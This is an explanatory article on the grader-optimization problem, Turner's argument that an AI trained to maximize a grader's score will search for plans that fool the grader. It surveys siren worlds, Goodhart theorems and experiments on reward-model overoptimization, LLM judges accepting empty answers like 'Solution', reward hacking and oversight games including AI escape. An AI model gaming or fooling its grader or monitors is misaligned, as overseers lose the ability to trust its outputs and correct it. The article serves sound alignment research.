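# The grader-optimization problem: why searching for the highest-rated plan finds plans that fool the rater

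## The argument and its thought experiments

Grader-optimization is a way of directing an AI system. It appears in several proposals for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, scores them. The designers train the actor to want high scores and hope that high-scoring plans will be good ones. In November 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal debate, that this arrangement gives the actor a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, and that the actor will find more as it grows more capable.

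Turner made the case in three posts. He wrote the first, "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs", with Garrett Baker. An adversarial input makes an evaluator give a badly wrong answer. Here, it is a plan that scores far above its worth. After asking several readers what they had understood, Turner decided the point had not come across, so he wrote a second post alone, "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans". The third, "Alignment allows 'nonrobust' decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading", sets out what he would build instead. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page lists it under 29 November.

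All three rely on shard theory, an account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope earlier that year. LessWrong defines shards as computations in a neural network, biological or artificial, that particular situations activate and that steer behaviour. When a shard leads to reward, it becomes more likely to activate again in similar situations. On this view, someone who values candy has many learned habits that push them toward candy, and need not have an internal candy score that they try to increase.

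### The design and the premises

Turner's running example is an AI that should make an enormous number of diamonds. A plan is any sequence of actions the AI could carry out. The grader can be anything that turns a plan into a score, such as a person, a model of a person, a trained network, or a formula that predicts the number of diamonds. Turner uses two standard terms to describe the designers' job. Outer alignment means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means training the actor to pursue high scores. At the limit, the actor performs an argmax, meaning it chooses the highest-scoring plan available to it.

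The first post also criticizes argmax by itself, in which designers fix a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) and have the machine search every possible plan for the one with the highest value. The usual example is AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent with unlimited computing power. This design has no separate actor with its own motive, but an exhaustive search still finds the grader's mistakes.

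Turner never numbers the steps of the argument, but they are easy to separate. Here, a plan counts as good if it does what the designers wanted and bad otherwise.

1. An actor that fully succeeds at its assigned aim wants its plan to score as high as possible, and wants nothing else. (This premise is about motivation.)
2. Among the plans open to the actor, some bad plan scores higher than every good plan. (This premise is about the grader.)
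3. A capable enough actor finds that plan, or another that scores at least as high. (This premise is about capability.)
4. Therefore a capable enough actor that fully succeeds at its assigned aim carries out a bad plan.

The inference is valid. Let G(p) be the score of a plan p, let b be the overrated bad plan, and let q be the plan the actor chooses. Then G(q) ≥ G(b), and G(b) > G(g) for every good plan g, so q cannot be good. The same conclusion follows without an exhaustive search, as long as the search finds a plan that scores higher than every good plan.

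Under the premise about motivation, training worked and the actor has exactly the aim its designers gave it. Turner objects that this aim was about scores, so successful inner alignment produces an agent that cares about evaluations of diamonds and has only a passing, instrumental interest in diamonds themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about the grader, which requires only that the grader give one bad plan a top rating. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. Turner adds that simpler goals do not seem to reduce the problem. He considers petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe, and in each case he expects a superintelligent actor that can plan over the real world to fool the grader. He infers that the problem comes from the design and has little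 to do with how complicated the goal is. But neither he nor Baker proves that every grader people could build would give some bad plan a top rating.

### Siren worlds

Eight years earlier, Stuart Armstrong argued for something close to the premise about the grader in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines an evil superintelligence confined by its keepers. It may only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with the steps that would bring each one about. It has to do this honestly, and is free only to choose which worlds to show. So it designs a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides horrors at a level of detail the inspectors will never reach. It can do this because the inspectors' criteria, including every clever check they might think of, are far simpler than a whole future.

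Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the scenario. Siren worlds still exist among the possible worlds, and an unconstrained search for whatever best passes inspection will find them. It will also find what he calls marketing worlds, which hide no deliberate evil but in which everything serves to make a good impression. He imagines two superintelligences whose worlds an outsider will score on a scale they both know. One looks after independently happy people without compelling them, while the other keeps puppets that can act out any feeling on demand. The world of puppets would likely score higher.

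His remedy is to search less. A thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, but they are also very unlikely to include a good one, and he guesses that finding good ones would take a search of at least a trillion. He also suggests limiting the search to worlds that differ only in, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already think are important. That leaves about 33 million candidates, which should be safe as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimizes for passing inspection.

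### Evaluation-child and value-child

In Armstrong's version, the search alone creates the danger. Turner adds an agent that wants high scores for their own sake, and the first post introduces this agent with a parable.

In Turner's thought experiment, a mother wants her son, who goofs off at school, to take his education seriously and have a good life. Turner gives her two options, both admittedly unrealistic. She can make him care intensely about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which gives evaluation-child, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which gives value-child.

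Each day the child chooses a plan. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother, which predicts a plan's consequences and adds a rating for hard work to a rating for good behaviour. He chooses the plan with the highest total he can think of. Value-child rejects a plan when he foresees that he would not be working hard. While the mother is still smarter than her son, the two versions act much alike. Both study and behave well, and she starts to relax.

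Then evaluation-child gets a little cleverer. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans a bit higher when they involve the teacher. His model of her has the same bias, so he puts slightly less effort into his schoolwork and spends more time near the gym teacher.

As he becomes much cleverer, he begins to study the model. He writes out her evaluation procedure as if it were a program and looks for weak points. He might find that drawing a certain string of odd marks on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left, makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child, now equally clever, sometimes eats a bit too much candy, but he is thinking about how his love of hard work might erode and how to prevent that.

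Both children eventually become superintelligent. Evaluation-child can then recite an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can represent, after which nothing about school affects what he does. In Turner's grimmer variant, reciting the argument takes more steps than writing and releasing a second superintelligence to do the persuading. Plans that release one then vastly outnumber plans that do not, so even a child who picked at random among the top-rated plans would probably release one. Value-child may be changing the world in ways his mother would dislike, and Turner grants that something could go wrong with him too. But value-child has no reason to look for the magic marks, because drawing them does not count as hard work.

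The gym teacher example relies on ordinary human bias and is hard to dispute. The blackboard example assumes that a faithful model of the mother's judgment would have such an input, which Turner supports with the general remark that people are not secure systems. The parable vividly shows what would happen if this premise about the grader were true, but it gives only modest grounds for believing it. It also assumes that the mother can install exactly the value she has in mind, and critics soon asked how she would do it.

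### The diamond-lovers and the two Bills

In the second post, Turner answers the objection that evaluation-child merely has imperfect values, and that every real agent's values will be a little off. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one about pink diamonds and the other about white, and expects that both would produce diamonds if they became superintelligent. He then compares the lover of white diamonds with an AI that its designers have aligned to evaluations of diamonds. If these two became superintelligent, he expects that the person would produce diamonds and the AI would not.

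In each pairing, someone's goal differs from simply wanting diamonds, so that alone cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Turner is also unsatisfied with the answer that pink and white are just closer together, and asks what happens, step by step, in each case. A white diamond is a diamond, so the plan that most pleases someone who wants white diamonds contains many diamonds. The AI prefers whichever plan the evaluator rates highest, and that plan may contain no diamonds at all. For the same reason, Turner is wary of treating the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. The label suggests that the two goals were close to begin with, and he thinks that wanting diamonds was never close to wanting a smart person to expect diamonds. He wrote again on 2 December, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one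 hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), that an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce does not care about diamonds.

Turner applies the distinction to an agent's own thinking in two stories about a man called Bill, which he offers as a quiz. In one, Bill finds his workshop windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, then gives himself a few more seconds for other ideas, because he has lost diamonds in the past by settling on the first one. He considers working out alternative explanations for the disappearance but decides against it, since that would probably slow him down. Bill evaluates both his options and his own thoughts throughout, yet Turner concludes that he is not a grader-optimizer. His thinking reliably leads him toward having more diamonds, and his good opinion of a plan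 is only a by-product.

In the other story, Bill flops down on his bed and wants only to believe that he has diamonds. As a boy, he would imagine going to school and also having tons of diamonds, and would briefly feel that he had found a wonderful plan. He later studied psychology and neuroscience to deceive himself better. Turner counts this Bill as a grader-optimizer, though he admits the story leaves open whether Bill wants a future state of his own brain or a high rating from some abstract test of plans.

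### How far the claim reaches

Many readers took the argument to be broader than Turner meant, and much of the second post narrows it. He objects to a trained agent that tries to get high scores, not to using a grader during training. Suppose that designers watch an agent move around and give it a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward reshapes the agent's circuits, and as a result the agent may come to want diamonds or something else, but it does not have to come to want reward.

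The argument also applies when the actor has no physical grader to tamper with. One commenter suspected that the first post switched between a grader in the world and a grader that evaluates plans in the agent's head. Turner answered that none of his arguments needed a grader that the actor could physically interact with. For example, the rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. A plan could exploit that rule even though Einstein is dead.

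Comparing a few plans and taking the best is fine too. Turner's example is thinking of five things to do with his brother and choosing the one that sounds the most fun. He would become a grader-optimizer only if his sole goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would evaluate as the most fun. Confusion persisted, and on 26 December 2022 he added a clarification to the first post, saying that the term covers cases where the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor is optimizing, not every optimizer that includes a grader. Some critics doubt that the distinction is that clear.

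In the second post, Turner responds to a reader's counterexample. Its grader gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan. An argmax over that grader returns the gum-chewing plan without running into any adversarial input. Turner conceded the case and added that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had raised something like it months earlier. The premise about the grader is false here because the grader makes no judgment that a plan could corrupt. Turner fell back on the narrower claim that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that plans over the real world and picks a plan that does what its designers wanted but that they could not have specified themselves. He applied this even to designers who want only five picked flowers or ten diamonds.

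This narrows the claim from graders in general to what people know how to build, but it weakens the argument only slightly. A grader that approves one prewritten plan is useful only to somebody who already has the plan, and people build a powerful planner to get plans that nobody has thought of.

Turner also accepts that safe graders exist in principle, as mathematical functions that give their highest score to something people would want. He thinks it unwise to look for them, citing the non-adversarial principle that designers should never build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Pairing an actor that tries to trick the grader with a grader that tries not to be tricked is like putting a small refrigerator inside a toaster to cool the bread. Even if the grader is never fooled, the system wastes effort because its parts work against each other.

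### The proposals it targets

Turner names several alignment proposals that he thinks the argument rules out, in whole or in part:

- Approval-directed agents take whichever action they expect an overseer to rate highest. They choose among actions, which are exponentially fewer than plans, so with a small set of actions Turner expects adversarial inputs to be a tame problem. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find seriously adversarial ones.
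- Approval-based amplification strengthens the overseer, typically by giving a person AI assistants to consult. Turner objects to it where the trained agent's ultimate motive is the strengthened overseer's rating.
- Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for working out what is valuable, in place of the values themselves. He rejects the forms in which the AI optimizes an idealized grader's verdict, for instance what a simulated universe of wiser, better-informed people would say about a plan.
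- Some schemes come from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The scheme he has in mind would search for plans after which a truthful reporter says that the diamond is still in the room.

Turner exempts one kind of indirect normativity, in which an AI computes which program its designers would recommend in an altruistic and superintelligent branch of humanity, runs that program, and shuts itself off. He gives this almost no chance of working in time, but it does not involve an agent searching for high grades. A commenter objected that the idealized grader must be at least as safe, since the simulated people could work out the same program and then, by simple text matching, give a 1 to the plan of running it and shutting down and a 0 to everything else. This works like the bubble-gum grader, except that the plan comes from the simulation.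 Turner accepted the objection for a grader that can decide by comparing text. He suspected that a real one could not, because it would have to understand the actor's internal state to be sure that the submitted plan was not running something dangerous in another programming language, and he tentatively kept his view.

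## Why a wider search selects for the grader's errors

A grader's score for a plan is the plan's true value plus some error. A plan can therefore score highest because it is good or because the grader has overrated it, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell which. Picking the highest score favours overrated plans even if the grader is right on average, and the more plans there are to pick from, the more overrated the top-scoring plan tends to be.

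### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate what each option is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the curse may help explain why decision makers distrust such recommendations.

Suppose the grader's errors average zero for every plan. Let p be the plan with the highest score and q the plan that is truly best. p's score is at least q's score. On average, q's score equals its true value, which is at least p's true value. So p's score is on average at least as high as p's true value, and it is strictly higher if errors ever put a worse plan on top.

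The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option that looks best falls short of its estimate by that much on average. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulated figures.

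In everyday life the curse is mild. Turner imagines choosing among three research directions and happening to be grumpy when he considers the second. He may pass over the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one believed about such options before estimating anything. This lowers unusually high estimates, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, they do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of one population and uses all of them to estimate how much such options usually vary. If the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right, the expected disappointment is zero, because the adjusted estimate is already the best guess given all the scores.

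Turner and Baker's first post explains why this remedy may fail in a very wide search. It assumes that the prior and the estimated variances are correct. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a search over enough plans will tend to find the plans where the flaw matters most.

### A worked example

Suppose a plan's score is its real value plus the grader's error, and the two are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then real value. The best of 10 plans scores about 2.2 on average, the best of 1,000 scores 4.6, and the best of a million scores 6.9. As the search widens, the score overstates the chosen plan's value by more, but the value also rises, from 1.1 to 2.3 to 3.4. With a perfect grader, the chosen plans would be worth 1.5, 3.2 and 4.9. The Bayesian remedy halves every score here, which corrects the expected value but leaves the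 order unchanged, so it picks the same plan.

Now suppose one plan in a million is worthless but scores 100 because of a flaw in the grader. Ordinary plans almost never score near 100, so a search that finds one of the worthless plans chooses it.

| Plans searched | Top score without the flaw | Real value of that plan | Chance of meeting the flaw | Average real value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
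| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 7.5 | 3.7 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

The flaw hardly matters in searches of up to a thousand plans. A search of a million does worse than a search of a thousand, and a search of ten million finds almost nothing of value. Smaller trials would give little warning, because a designer who ran a hundred trial searches of a thousand plans each would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the flaw.

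The example also shows that the remedy can fail when the prior is wrong. A Bayesian who believes that all errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the score of 100 to 50 and still prefers that plan to every other. Only someone who already suspected the grader's flaw would lower the score to nearly 0.

So when errors are independent of value, Turner's conclusion requires a grader with rare, extreme errors, not just an imperfect one, and a search wide enough to reach those errors. Random sampling needs about a million tries to find this flaw, but an actor that studies the grader, as evaluation-child does, might find it without going through plans one at a time.

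If error and value are correlated, selection can do harm even without extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where both are normally distributed. When value has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the share of a very high score that comes from value is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that value varies more than error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −1/4, so the plans get worse as one selects harder for score. This could happen with a grader that overrates showy plans, if making a plan showy takes effort away from the real work.

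### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of the bad case. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Write V for a plan's true value and E for the error. The theorem concerns someone who keeps only plans with V + E ≥ t and raises the threshold t without limit. Its conditions are:

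- V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a huge sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge. Formally, P(E₁ + E₂ > x)/P(E > x) tends to 2.
- V has a much lighter tail than E, in the sense that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(E > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, scores rise without limit, but the average value of the plans that pass the threshold approaches the average value of all plans, so the chosen plan ends up no better on average than one picked at random.

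Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³. To score 100, a worthless plan needs an error of 100 and a plan worth 3 needs an error of 97, which is only about 10% more likely, so being good hardly helps a plan reach the threshold. With standard normal errors and a threshold of just 10, the plan worth 3 is more than a hundred billion times more likely to pass than the worthless one.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average value of the selected plans grows without limit if value has no upper limit and the error is independent of value, with a tail that falls off faster than any exponential. The result depends on that independence. They describe a grader whose errors average zero at every level of value but occur only on plans worth between −1 and 1, where they are normally distributed. If those errors are larger than the natural spread of value, nearly all the highest scores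 go to these middling plans.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed a strong case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where value is small. As the score rises, value falls to its lowest possible level.

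The theorems don't establish what kind of errors a real grader makes. They show that whether Turner's premise about the grader holds depends on the tail of its error distribution and on how its errors relate to value. Someone would have to determine both for each grader.

### Three graders for diamond plans

Turner and Baker sketch three ways of grading a plan for making diamonds, and describe what might defeat each of them.

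In the first, people with AI assistance spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds the plan will produce in the next 100 years, and their estimate is the score. Turner and Baker expect that some long sequence of actions would impair everyone involved, so that they stop early and return an enormous number.

The second grader predicts the state of the world 100 years after the plan and applies a simple formula that counts diamond crystals. It may be easier to have many diamonds on that one date than to keep them. The search may also favour plans whose consequences the grader gets badly wrong, or find something that the formula counts as diamond but its designers would not.

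The third uses a humanlike concept of diamond. A diamond shard responds more strongly to a plan the more diamonds it predicts the plan will produce, and the strength of that response is the plan's score. The winning plan then produces whatever objects activate the concept most strongly, and these may not be diamonds.

In the second and third cases, an ordinary modelling error is enough to make the grader fail, even if nobody is manipulated. The first case depends on a claim about human psychology that nobody can test over 5,000 years. Turner and Baker don't estimate how rare plans that fool the grader are, although the worked example shows that this is the number that matters.

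In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner gives a reason to expect more plans that fool the grader in the real world than in a video game such as Dota 2. He says it is probably much harder to arrange the game so that someone looking at it feels compelled to give it a ridiculously high rating than to do the same in the real world, where a plan can exploit the grader's particular insecurities and past.

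### Which kind of Goodhart's law

Many readers saw all this as an instance of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide the law into four:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. This is the half of each score that turned out to be error in the worked example.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. An anemometer, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The worthless plans that score 100 belong here.
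- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since Bayesian adjustment corrects for it. They find the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply. That sharp change is also why adjusting the score from 100 to 50 did no good.

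Turner objected that the label hides the mechanism. A commenter on the first post, apparently David Manheim, since he writes as a co-author of the paper on the four variants, answered that grader-optimization is "trivially" adversarial Goodhart. He pointed to that paper's version of Campbell's law, in which an agent sees which measure a regulator uses and then makes its own selections so that the regulator's later choices serve the agent's goals. He also recommended Manheim's solo paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In one of its models, an opponent picks out the cases where the victim's measure is noisiest, so the victim's search for high values picks up mostly noise.

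The classification seems right, although another of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases fits better. In their "cobra effect", a regulator gives an agent an incentive tied to a measure, and the agent then exploits the measure. The name comes from a story that people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In grader-optimization too, the designers give the actor its incentive to raise the score. Turner's complaint can therefore still hold, because a designer who thinks only of an imperfect measure will try to improve it, while one who sees where the adversary came from may decide not to create one.

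### Measurements on reward models and AI judges

Researchers have measured this selection effect in language models. In these experiments, selection happens through training or through choosing among samples, and doesn't require an agent that wants a high score. So the experiments bear on the premises about the grader and the search, but don't test the premise about motivation.

In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models of the GPT-3 generation. A reward model is a network trained to predict human ratings. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either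 by sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy rated highest (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning, and checked how the gold model rated the results.

As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from what the original model would write. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

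The fall in the gold score rules out independent, normally distributed error as the whole explanation, since with that kind of error more selection always helps. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score. A language model five times larger did not exploit the proxy more, since the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This seems to conflict with the idea that more capable actors find more mistakes, but the larger model was only writing better answers, not trying to study the proxy. Gao and colleagues say that their setup does not capture adversarial Goodhart.

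Kwa and colleagues examined the tails directly by using open reward models of the time to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. An optimizer they ran to search for high-scoring sequences found only modest scores. These results suggest light-tailed errors, though they could not rule out worse errors among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They think the decline that Gao and colleagues saw probably came from errors that depend on value, and mention heavier tails in OpenAI's models as another possibility.

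Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) accidentally found a case much closer to the magic marks on the blackboard, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model on reasoning problems, using a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to compare each answer with a reference answer and output yes or no. A yes earned a reward. Training collapsed. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them, yet the judge kept accepting these answers.

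Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers of this sort, such as a single space or a lone colon, on several judges and five sets of questions. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted them 66% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 51%. GPT-4o accepted 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%, so bigger judges were not always better. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgments, did not reliably help.

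Retraining did help. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to an existing set of 160,000 training examples. None of the additions matched the ten test answers. The two judges trained on the larger set wrongly accepted almost none of those answers on the general questions and at most about 5% on a harder set. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. The original 160,000 examples explain part of the improvement, because a judge trained on those alone accepted just 0.1% on the general questions, though up to 11.5% on the harder set. These rates also cover only ten fixed strings, and a new round of training against the retrained judge could turn up different ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the end of an answer, where a model might put phrases that make it sound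 as if it had checked its work.

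## Whether the grader can be secured or the search limited

Zhao and colleagues made their judges resistant to ten known strings, but a more general defence is needed against an actor that keeps looking for new ones. Turner and his readers discussed several such defences. Some strengthen the grader, and others make the actor search less hard.

### Keeping the grader ahead of the actor

One possible fix is to improve the grader whenever the actor improves, so that the actor can never fool it. This relies on plans being easier to check than to make, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Turner denies that this holds when the actor knows how the grader works and designs its plan to exploit the grader's weaknesses. He suspects that even a human grader would fail against a human actor. If someone knew that Turner was grading plans for making diamonds, and wanted only a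 high score, an honest plan would not be their best option. He sees no reason for this to change as both sides get smarter, because a smarter actor also understands the grader better.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of its own level, and about 90% confident that nobody will do so even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Both figures are personal judgments rather than calculations. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that a grader can make errors and still be good enough if the actor can't exploit them. That seems right. The argument depends on the actor finding a bad plan that the grader overrates, so Turner could be correct about security while a particular actor and grader still work safely together.

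Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. They had language models play four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers.
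- In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects programs for hidden malicious behaviour.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

Engels and colleagues rated each model's skill on each side of each game using the Elo scale from chess. They compared these ratings with the model's rating on a public chatbot leaderboard, their measure of general ability. They then calculated the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. In chess, the weaker player can expect to score about 9% at that gap. The calculation allows for oversight in stages, where each trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

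The overseer's chance of success was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 9.4% in Wargames and 51.7% in Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These results fit Turner's pessimism, but they concern a grader weaker than the actor, and his estimates are about graders that are equal or better. The way skill grew with general ability is more relevant to his estimates. Overseers gained more skill than their opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but less in Backdoor Code. Keeping the grader ahead may therefore work better for some tasks than for others. However, the games were simple, and the models misbehaved only because they were prompted to.

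In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the 90% estimate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, while a grader checked each answer against a list of criteria. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models that took no part in the training served as a check. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria the grader had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected.

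With the weaker grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. So, as Turner predicted, even a grader much stronger than the actor was not secure, but the exploitation stopped growing, which is better than his argument suggests. However, this actor was only responding to training and showed no sign of trying to study its grader.

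The stronger grader didn't solve the problem. When judges compared answers without the list of criteria, they preferred those of the original, untrained model. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

### More graders, critics and alarms

One commenter suggested using many graders with different training or different information, and looking for plans they all rate highly, but suspected that a superintelligence would still find a way to fool them all. Turner answered that adding graders leaves the actor trying to trick each of them.

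Extra graders help less when they make the same mistakes. If two graders each overrate one plan in a million, and do so independently, only one plan in a trillion fools both. But if they share a flaw, the second grader doesn't help against plans that exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of shared flaws. Their weaker grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but the two made nearly the same kinds of mistake. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion.

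A second model can also act as a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles and defended its answers, while a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In some runs, a critic first told the judge whether it agreed with the answer and why. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A critic can reduce overrating, the error that matters most to Turner's argument, but these judges still accepted some wrong answers, and nobody had trained the stronger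 model to fool them.

Another idea is to give the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious, such as one that begins by programming a new superintelligence. Turner replies that a grader with this check is still a grader, so the check has to work on every plan the actor might find. A variant would penalize the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses. That requires reading the actor's thoughts, and Turner points out that whatever reads them could also have adversarial inputs.

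It may help to leave the alarm's output out of the actor's score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model when its training signal comes from that helper, and less likely when its goal has little to do with the helper's output. An alarm that only alerts people would therefore give the actor less reason to evade it. But if designers scrap every actor that sets off the alarm and train another, they are again selecting for actors that evade it.

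### A grader that can refuse

Turner and Baker first considered a grader made up of people with AI assistance who study a plan for 5,000 years. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes on alignment, said that a sensible evaluator wouldn't look at the plan straight away. Wei Dai would spend the first 4,999 years slowly and carefully improving the evaluator and the AI helpers. If judging the plan still seemed unsafe after that, the evaluator would return an error instead of a score.

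Turner answered that the actor will hack this procedure too, unless it amounts to a perfectly robust function from plans to scores. That condition is stronger than necessary, because a grader that can refuse only has to notice which plans it can't judge, rather than judge every plan correctly. But the most dangerous plans may seem the easiest to judge, and a grader that refuses everything is useless.

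Some experimental evidence supports erring on the side of refusal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a small model against deliberately flawed graders while an exact grader also scored every answer. The model learned to exploit graders that were too lenient. With one of them, its true reward was lower in every repetition than that of a model trained on exact scores, and with another the damage was greater.

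Wei Dai also compared the problem to grant-making, building on an analogy by Daniel Kokotajlo. Funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, read many proposals, and some applicants write theirs to exploit the reader. Funders know about this danger and try to make their evaluations harder to fool, rather than concluding that choosing the best proposal is hopeless.

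Turner thought the comparison failed. Funders cannot avoid applicants who want money and status, so they have good reason to protect themselves. But someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with agents whose only aim is to impress the funders, especially agents that might one day write out the funders' decision procedure as a program. The comparison does show that an imperfect grader can be useful against people who try to fool it, but it gives little reason to expect the same against an actor far more capable than any applicant.

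### Showing the grader the actor's reasoning

Shah thought Turner was imagining a grader that sees only the finished plan. Suppose a plan says to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Someone who sees only those instructions may not know what the DNA does, but the system that wrote the plan presumably does. Shah would therefore give the grader all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the model's entire training history. Such a grader could reject any plan found by searching for the grader's errors. It would also reject plans that make the AI much more capable without improving the grader to match.

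This is the best repair to the grader, because it removes the actor's advantage of knowing what a plan is for. It also answers part of Turner's argument that plans are not easy to check, since an actor would have to hide its intent as well as its plan's effects. One commenter objected that people who could read an AI's reasoning that well could use the same skill to give it the right goals directly.

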